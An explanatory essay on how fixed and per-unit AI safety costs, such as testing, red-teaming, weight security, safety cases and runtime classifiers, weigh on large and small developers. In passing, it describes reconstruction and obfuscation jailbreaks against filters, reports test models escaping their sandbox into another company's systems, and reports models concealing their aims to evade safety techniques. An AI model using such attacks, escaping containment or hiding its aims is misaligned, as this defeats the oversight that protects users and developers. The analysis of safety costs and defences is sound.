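# Fixed and per-unit safety costs in AI, and how a developer's size changes their burden

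## What makes a safety cost fixed or per-unit?

To keep their models from doing harm, companies that develop large AI models hire safety researchers, test each new model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. A *safety cost* is anything a developer gives up to make or keep a model safe: money, computing power, time, usefulness or sales. Fixed safety costs stay the same however much people use the model, while per-unit costs recur with every use. A developer's *scale*, meaning the amount of use or revenue it can spread a cost over, helps a great deal with fixed costs and hardly at all with per-unit costs.

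Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on a team that tests its models for dangerous behaviour. It also runs a filter, a second AI model that reads every message and blocks the harmful ones, at a tenth of a cent per message. At one billion messages a year, the filter costs $1 million. If usage grows tenfold, the filter costs $10 million, but the testing team still costs $5 million because it tests the same models however many people use them.

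The testing team is a *fixed cost*, one that does not change with how much customers use the model. The filter is a *per-unit cost*, which the developer incurs again on every use; economists say marginal cost. Write F for the fixed cost, v for the per-unit cost and q for the number of units served, here messages. The total is F + vq, and dividing by q gives

safety cost per unit = F/q + v

As q grows, F/q shrinks towards zero and v stays where it is.

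| Messages a year | Testing, per message | Filter, per message | Total, per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 5 billion | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 10 billion | 0.05 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.15 cents |
| 100 billion | 0.005 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.105 cents |

The two terms are equal when q = F/v, which here is $5 million divided by $0.001, or five billion messages. Testing costs the developer more than filtering below that volume and less above it. At 100 billion messages, testing makes up a little under 5% of the total.

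How much either term disadvantages a developer also depends on its rival. Suppose a developer with one billion messages competes with one that has ten billion and takes exactly the same precautions. The smaller firm pays 0.45 cents more per message, all of it for testing. Compared with a rival that runs no filter, either firm pays an extra 0.1 cents per message for its filter, however large it grows. (A large developer may be able to build a cheaper filter, in which case v differs between firms too.) Formal work on AI markets makes the same distinction. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) treats safety investment as a sum that firms choose in advance, while the costs of accidents and of inference (running a trained model to produce answers) grow in proportion to the tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes.

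### The "alignment tax"

AI safety researchers usually call these costs the *alignment tax*, or safety tax. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In the talk, the tax was the gap between a system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. Rohin Shah, commenting on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post sharing the talk, described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety".

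The idea began as Yudkowsky's claim about delay. In a piece that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page dates to February 2017, he argued that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that was less. Christiano's version was closer to a claim about lost ability. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, now counts developer time, extra computing power and reduced performance.

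That breadth makes the word "tax" a bit misleading for questions about a developer's size. A shop may pay both a licence fee and a sales tax, but only the sales tax grows with its sales.

*Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for AI Impacts in 2020, describes three ways a safe system can lose to an unsafe one: it performs worse, costs more to build or run, or arrives later. A commenter objected to grouping building and running costs together, arguing that a big handicap in building costs is easier to sustain than a big handicap in running costs. Kokotajlo, who was thinking about which systems might come to control the future, expected the costs of creating a system to matter much more than the costs of operating it. The disagreement is partly about q, the amount a system is used. Most of the cost of a rarely used system is incurred before it is finished, but the commenter's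 view seems more applicable to a system that answers billions of messages.

### Leike's three taxes

The division that maps most closely onto fixed and per-unit costs comes from Jan Leike, then head of a safety team at OpenAI, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The essay is no later than 6 January 2023, when a reader posted a link to it on LessWrong, so its figures are history by now. Leike's three are:

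- *performance taxes*, where the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned one would have;
- *development taxes*, meaning the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers;
- *time-to-deployment taxes*, the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

A performance tax is a per-unit cost, even though it may come from a one-time training run. If training leaves a model slightly worse at translation, every customer who asks for a translation gets a worse result. Leike proposed measuring the tax by how much more computing power the aligned model needs at inference to match the unaligned model's score on a task. If it needs T% more than before, the tax is T%. This is the same kind of quantity as a safeguard's *overhead*, which is the extra computing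 power the safeguard needs, as a percentage of what inference needs without it.

One way to spend the extra computing power is "best-of-n", where the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best. Always running best-of-2 doubles the computing power used, so the tax is 100%. Leike's second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. By Leike's own definition, the tax is 30%, because a tenth of the tasks take four times as much computing power and the rest take the same as before, for a total of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 times the original. The essay gives 40% because it multiplied 4 by 10%, which counts all four answers as extra instead of only the three additional ones.

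The conversion is useful because it turns a vague loss of quality into something a developer can add to v, but it assumes that more computing power can restore the lost quality. That often isn't true of a *false refusal*, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, because a model that has learned to refuse a certain sort of question may refuse it four times out of four. After a commenter on the 2020 essay proposed measuring everything as a percentage overhead, Kokotajlo raised a different difficulty, which is that the exchange rate between quality and price depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo suggested that in a slowly changing economy, being twice as intelligent might be worth as much as costing a quarter of the price, while in a struggle between rival powers it might be worth as much as costing a hundredth.

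A performance tax can also be negative. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) by starting each task with a prompt that set the model up as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Small models did markedly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did somewhat better.

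Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who connect their own software to a model can easily switch suppliers, so a developer that is 10% more expensive could lose many of them in the long run. This was his judgement, and he gave no data on how customers respond to price. His essay's closest evidence is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted than either. Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

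The same essay describes a case where a developer could bear a far larger tax. Suppose a developer uses AI systems for its own alignment research, and the computing would cost 1% of what its next model costs to develop. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which is unpleasant but affordable. A per-unit cost of that size would make a product with millions of users commercially unviable, but the research involves few units and no customers comparing prices.

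Development taxes are fixed costs. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. Leike gave a "pretty rough" estimate that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He wrote that most of this effort did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken about as much work.

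*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues, provides a partial check on Leike's guess. The two main stages of InstructGPT's training took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.) The percentage leaves out experimental runs, salaries and the roughly 40 contractors who wrote and rated answers, so it is consistent with Leike's guess but only weak evidence for it.

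It's also debatable how much of this money was a safety cost, because the training made the model far more useful to customers, and in most cases InstructGPT still followed instructions that could lead to harm. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the training lowered the model's scores on several public tests of language ability. They reversed most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into the new training, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

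Time-to-deployment taxes are *delay costs*, which are what a developer loses by training or releasing a model later than it could have. For GPT-3, OpenAI needed about nine months to collect example answers, collect ratings, train on both and evaluate the result. By the time of Leike's essay, it could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it reused data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to last, since more capable models would at some point need new techniques, and the infrastructure for those was still being built.

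Delay doesn't fit the formula well. It isn't part of v, because no single use causes it. It also doesn't behave like F, because a month's delay costs a developer roughly what the model would have earned in that month, which is more for a developer with more customers. Competition can add to the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

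### Fixed with respect to what?

Leike called development effort independent of size, meaning the size of the model. In F/q + v, a cost is "fixed" if it does not depend on usage. A cost can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. For example, a round of alignment training takes more computing power for a larger model, but the amount does not depend on how many people later use the model.

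A cost is fixed only with respect to something in particular, and sorting costs into just fixed and per-unit hides some differences that matter for small developers. It helps to ask what would make the developer pay again.

| The developer pays again for each | Example | The cost per message falls when |
|---|---|---|
| firm (once only) | writing the code for a filter | total use grows |
| release | testing a new model | each model gets more use |
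| customer | checking who an applicant is | each customer sends more messages |
| use | running the filter | the filter itself gets cheaper |

A *per-release cost* is a fixed cost that recurs with each new model. If two developers serve the same number of messages, but one releases one model a year and the other releases five, the second pays for five rounds of testing and spreads each round over a fifth as many messages. Leike's nine months and three months show how the first two rows can mix. OpenAI never had to repeat some of the work on the first pipeline, but it had to do the rest again for the next model.

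Per-customer costs are easy to misclassify. Suppose a developer spends $20 checking the identity of each business that wants access to a model's more dangerous abilities, and the average business then sends 1,000 messages a year. Over the first year, the check costs two cents per message, whether the developer has a hundred such customers or a hundred thousand. The cost falls to 0.2 cents only if the average customer sends ten times as many messages, so a small developer with a few heavy users can have a lower cost per message than a large one with many occasional users.

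Some costs are also fixed only within a range. One employee who reviews the conversations that a filter flags is a fixed cost until there are more conversations than one person can read and the developer has to hire a second. Over enough years of growth, the cost of reviewers looks much like a per-unit cost. F can also rise because the developer chooses to raise it. Leike expected companies to put larger teams on aligning larger models, since models that cost more to develop justify more effort. A big developer may therefore have a bigger safety budget than a small one even if no rule or technical need requires it.

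## What do the fixed costs consist of, and how large are they?

A real developer's fixed safety costs go well beyond the $5 million testing team in the earlier example. They include safety researchers and the chips they use, training that makes a model behave safely, tests before release, outside evaluators, security against theft, and written safety plans. None of these costs rises just because customers send more messages, but most rise with something else, such as the number of models a developer releases or how dangerous those models could be.

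### Research and safety training

In the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) tried to count the people whose job is AI safety and called the result a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

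The percentage depends heavily on who counts as a safety worker, which Mentat objects is not clearly defined. An engineer who trains a model to refuse questions about explosives might or might not count. The companies' own answers don't help much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on nine developers, asked companies roughly how many technical staff their safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported ten or more people working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards).

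Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 proposal for more openness about AI development, comes with a snapshot of the company's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Safety work would be a smaller share of all the computing power Anthropic uses, which includes running models for customers. The figure also covers only one week, so a single large experiment could shift it.

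Of these costs, research comes closest to being a one-time cost. A method for detecting deception, for example, can be useful on successive models until they change so much that it stops working. But experiments get more expensive as models grow, because researchers usually want to study the large models that customers will use.

Developers repeat safety training for each new model, which takes engineers, chips and people to rate answers. Leike estimated the cost for InstructGPT at 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, when models were far less capable. Developers have since added new goals to this training. For example, OpenAI described training models against scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, and said it was expanding the team that works on the problem.

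### Tests before release

Before a release, developers try to find out whether the model could do serious harm. The Future of Life Institute grades developers on their tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. It also looks for trials that measure how much a model helps people with such tasks, and for rewards to outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists consultations with outside experts and "policy vulnerability testing", in which staff and specialists probe a model on particular policy topics.

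The two main costs of a capability test are people and runs. Specialists write the tasks, work out how to get the model's best performance and judge the results. The model attempts each task, usually several times because its results vary. These runs can be cheap. The Institute cites work in which Anthropic's Mythos model wrote working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, in the cheapest cases for under $50 a run. At $50 a run, the runs for a hacking test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost $50,000. That is less than a year's pay for one specialist, so the people probably cost more than the runs in a test of this size. Harder tasks that take the model longer would make the runs more expensive.

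Red-teaming means paying people to try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI launched a $500,000 public red-teaming challenge as part of its work on scheming. The sponsor of a contest like this chooses the sum and also gets a lot of unpaid work, since most entrants win nothing.

*Apollo Research*, a page of excerpts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rough guess at the cost of a whole testing programme. The blogger put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. Because companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, the blogger supposed, "for the sake of argument", that OpenAI would need $25 million to replicate their work. The same passage puts the cost of training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, at $25 billion or more, at least a thousand times as much. These are informal guesses, but the true cost of testing would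 have to be many times higher to take up much of a leading developer's training budget.

At least part of each of these costs recurs with every release. A developer can reuse its tasks and software on the next model, but it has to rerun the tests and have someone interpret the new results.

### Outside evaluators

Developers also let outsiders test their models, and they don't always pay for it. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, had tested GPT-5.5 before release, as had Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan and FAR.AI. OpenAI said it had no financial ties to the two government bodies or to METR, though it gives outside assessors free use of its models where they need it. Taxpayers and donors therefore cover part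 of the cost of testing some of the world's largest developers' models.

However, the evaluators have limited time. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because METR lacked capacity and partly because it was prioritizing a longer project already under way with OpenAI. A small developer whose models attract less concern may find it harder to get free help, and would then have to pay for testing or go without.

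Outside tests before a release have been short. Of the four surveyed companies that commissioned them, two said that the longest continuous access they had given any evaluator was more than two weeks. (The next option up was more than three.) Newer arrangements are longer. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced in November 2026 that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside:

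- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that comes to two years of one person's labour.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by a nonprofit that takes no payment. OpenAI covers the computing power and provides devices and workspace.
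- METR plans two assessments, one of a large training run and one of OpenAI's monitoring, under terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Even when an evaluator charges nothing, the developer has to vet the visiting evaluators, give them a secure place to work and make its own researchers available. It also reads the reports before publication to check for confidential details it may want removed. The staff time this takes depends on the depth of the assessment, not on how many people use ChatGPT. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the fuller access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September would presumably take more staff time.

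### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. To protect them, a developer needs security engineers, limits on staff access, network monitoring and guarded hardware.

The cost of protecting a model's weights depends mainly on who might try to steal them. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out a lone criminal. A small developer with a very capable model could attract the same thieves as a large one, but would have far fewer sales to pay for its defences. Having more customers raises the cost indirectly, because the developer usually keeps copies of the weights in more data centres and has to guard each of them. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download, has no reason to protect the weights once it has released them.

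It is hard to say how much of a security budget is a safety cost, because the same guards and engineers also protect trade secrets and customers' data, which a company would want to protect even if its model were harmless.

Security now has to contain a developer's own models as well as keep out thieves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and got into the systems of the code-hosting company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI then spent two weeks hardening its research systems and attacking them to look for weaknesses.

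### Safety frameworks and safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of safety document, which companies write at different rates. A safety framework is a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing the risks of the company's most advanced systems. The company writes it once and then revises it; Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.1 by mid-2026. A safety case is a structured argument that one system is safe enough to use in a particular way, so each system needs its own.

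Most of the cost of a safety case probably comes from gathering the evidence rather than writing it up. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketch rests on a study of possible risks, consultations with experts, test results, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how much the system might improve after release. A developer that pays for thorough testing already has much of this evidence.

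### Why the costs don't stay fixed

A developer that releases models more often pays for more rounds of testing, but the price of each round also changes. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the safety case allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and a limited amount of further training. If the system improves by more than that, the developer has to prepare a new case, even if customers would still regard the system as the same model.

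It is also harder to show that a more capable model is safe. A developer can argue that a weak model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, and capability tests are enough to support this. If a model does well on those tests, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. At that point the developer has to pay for new safeguards and research as well as tests.

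OpenAI reached such a point in August 2026. An unreleased model, Astra, did so well in its tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own framework. Constantin reports that after this and the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it. OpenAI's monitoring bill will rise if it does more of this research, even if it gains no customers, so extra sales will lower the monitoring cost per sale only if they grow faster than the research.

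Testing has also spread to earlier stages of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the incident supports it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safety measures for three stages: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them when the company's own staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. A developer that once paid for one round of tests before release now has safety costs at every stage.

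Tests may also become less informative for the same money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic, before selling shares to the public, warned investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. The company warned that this could reduce its ability to measure how well aligned the models are.

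A developer can reduce its fixed costs by reusing data and code from one model to the next, as OpenAI did after GPT-3. Anthropic's models now do a growing share of its research, including safety research, which might reduce the number of staff it needs. But the company warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine the safety research it was doing.

The cost of safety work includes what its chips and staff would otherwise have done. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research (making models more powerful). If the lab takes chips for safety research from its customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes them from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up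 but delays the better service those capabilities would have brought.

If customers would gain a lot once the lab finishes the most advanced technology, delay would do more harm, so the chips for safety should come from customers alone. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research too. In the main version of the model, moving chips from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. The three-way choice between customers, capability research and safety is realistic, though. When chips are scarce, a fixed amount of safety computing costs more as customers' demand grows, because the developer gives up more valuable sales to provide it.

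### What a large and a small developer buy

The Future of Life Institute's survey allows a direct comparison between OpenAI and Z.ai, although the answers are the companies' own.

| Item | OpenAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | several teams, no number given | ten or more |
| Outside tests before release | seven organisations | none commissioned |
| Safety framework | published, still putting it into practice | none published |
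| Emergency response | formal plans, ability to withdraw a model worldwide | formal plan, ability to withdraw a model worldwide, live drill in the past year |

Z.ai has far fewer outside tests than OpenAI. In the Institute's grades for risk assessment, which covers testing, OpenAI got a C+ and Z.ai got an F. But Z.ai says it has prepared for emergencies as much as OpenAI has. A small firm can manage drills and duty rosters because they need organisation more than money.

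Size explains only part of this. Alibaba Cloud also got an F for risk assessment, though it belongs to one of China's largest companies. The Institute urged it to publish a full safety framework, and the cost of writing one almost certainly isn't the obstacle. xAI got an F overall, and the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, which is consistent with Olson's count of two or three people.

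Much of what large developers buy is also more than the minimum. To test competently for one danger, a developer needs someone who understands it, a good set of tasks and the computing power to run them. It also helps to have a version of the model without refusal training, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. That minimum doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has. But three outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, when OpenAI could have used only one. Second and third opinions can catch mistakes in the first, and a large developer has more reason to pay for them because a failure could harm more people and do more damage to its business.

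The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on the level of risk it will accept. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Showing that a system meets that standard would take far more work than showing that it failed one hacking test.

The blogger's $25 million would pay for a broad programme. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or $25 million every three hours and a bit. The same programme would take half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $50 million a year. The start-up could much more easily afford a specialist and $50,000 of runs for the hacking test, but it would still know little about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

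## What does it cost to filter every exchange?

A filter like the one in the first example is called a *runtime classifier*. When a customer's message arrives, the classifier scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is below a threshold the developer has chosen, the main model starts to answer. The same classifier, or another one, reads the answer as it appears and keeps updating the score. If the score crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

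The cost of filtering grows with use because the classifier has to process every word. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a monitor's cost as the number of tokens it reads times one price, plus the number it writes times another. A classifier that only produces a score writes almost nothing, so most of its cost comes from reading.

The cost of filtering a conversation can grow faster than its length. If a classifier rereads the whole conversation whenever someone adds a message, a conversation of 20 equally long messages requires 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 messages' worth of reading, over ten times as much as reading each message once. Developers avoid much of this extra work by caching, or storing the classifier's earlier calculations for reuse.

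The overhead also depends on how large the second model is compared with the first. A monitor about as capable as the main model could double the cost of serving customers, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Most of the progress since 2025 has come from monitoring exchanges with a smaller model, or with hardly any model at all.

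### Anthropic's first filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a pair of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. The team multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and also had a model invent new attacks.

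They trained two classifiers on the results, one for the customer's message and one for the answer. At each token, the answer classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

The prototype was hard to break but impractical. The team paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours searching without finding one. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were protecting.

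Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version of its filters, built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and trained on many more examples of harmless content. In a test on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, these filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of inference. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase.

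Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% by applying their costs per token to a sample of real queries and assuming efficient software, including caching. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million a year on inference would pay another $23.7 million for the filters.

In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, four participants still got past the improved filters on all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

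### The 2026 successor

Anthropic built its next version in response to two kinds of attack that had got past the first. In a reconstruction attack, someone scatters a forbidden question through harmless-looking text, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checks only the answer is unlikely to block what looks like a discussion of food flavorings.

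In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the requests, whereas a smaller model had read the answers before.

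To reduce the cost, they built a *cascade*. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second reading rather than a refusal. It cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost about 0.43 times (1/3 + 0.1) as much as reading everything with the large classifier.

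The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from newer underlying models and better software, which alone made the large classifier three times cheaper. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The small classifier made up about 77% of the cascade's cost because it still processed every exchange.

The last step was to replace the small classifier with an *activation probe*. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the system normally discards after use. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange is probably harmful. Because the probe reuses the main model's activations, no second model has to process the text.

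Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with two of Google's open-weight models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need.

Training a probe to score an unfinished answer takes some care, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and two exchanges can open with the same harmless words before only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% suspicion throughout the shared opening. The team instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most suspicious, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without being penalised. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set off an alarm.

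In the finished system, the probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two judgements:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are *logits*, where zero means even odds and a positive number means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives an exchange +2 and the classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the exchange would go through with a threshold of zero. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of saved attacks, the pair did much better than either alone.

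The team ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the four designs, with the first one's compute set at 100. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk weaknesses found | Red-teaming attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
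|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the last system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. If it were as weak as the two-stage cascade, the same number of attempts would have found only 1.7 weaknesses on average, so finding one is not surprising. At the first system's rate, the average would still have been only 3.7.

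Some attackers are also more dangerous than paid participants. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

How much refusals fell depends on the starting point. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the announcement of the new system, reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the first system in the table, Anthropic's later version of the old design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two systems between the first and last in the table had lower refusal rates than the final one.

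### Why the same filter costs 3.5% and 1%

Anthropic describes the cost of the new filter as a 40-fold reduction, a relative cost of 3.5, and an overhead of about 1%. The 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier (150 divided by 3.5 is 43). The 3.5 is a percentage of what the old pair of classifiers cost. Neither figure measures how much the filter adds to the cost of running Claude.

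If the old pair of filters had the same 23.7% overhead as the 2025 filters, the new filter adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. This is approximate because the old pair in the table used somewhat different models from those in the 2025 paper, but it is close to the 1% that Anthropic announced.

Anthropic's 1% overhead is for a filter "applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Overhead is a percentage of the main model's cost, and Opus was Anthropic's largest and most expensive line at the time. If the same filter were used with a model that cost a fifth as much to run, and sent the same share of traffic to its second-stage classifier, the overhead would be about 5%. A developer that sells mostly small, cheap models would therefore need a smaller second-stage classifier to reach 1%.

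The overhead of any two-stage filter follows from a short formula:

overhead = first stage + share passed on × second stage

Suppose a probe passes 5% of traffic to a classifier that would add 25% to inference costs if it read everything. The classifier then adds 0.05 × 25% = 1.25%, and the probe adds perhaps another 0.1%. For the developer that spends $100 million on inference, the filter costs about $1.35 million instead of $25 million, though it is still a per-unit cost.

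The share passed on depends on what customers ask about. If a developer serves many biologists, its probe would probably pass on more than 5% of exchanges, because legitimate work on viruses resembles the content the probe looks for. If the share rose to 20%, the second stage would add 5%.

### A filter that costs one extra layer

The formula comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They asked how much of a classifier's work the main model had already done. Besides probes, they tried retraining a copy of the main model's final layer to judge whether a prompt was asking for help with biological weapons. The copy starts from the output of the earlier layers, so it adds only one layer's worth of computing, plus the computing needed to process a short question at the end of the prompt asking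 whether the prompt is harmful.

This one-layer filter detected dangerous prompts about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% overhead. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier that adds between 2% and 9%. The study puts the filter's own overhead at 4.25% and that of the lowest-overhead probes at 0.1%, but both figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.

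The one-layer filter and one of the probes also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. With the most expensive classifier as the second stage, they cut the total cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The one-layer filter was generally more accurate, but the probe was better when the budget was very tight.

However, nobody had tried to break these particular filters, because the real jailbreaks in the test had been designed to get past other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a cascade gives attackers an extra opening, because an attack that fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. Red-teamers later attacked the combination of probe and classifier in the 2026 system, but their results don't show how well the one-layer filter would resist attack.

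### Results from other developers

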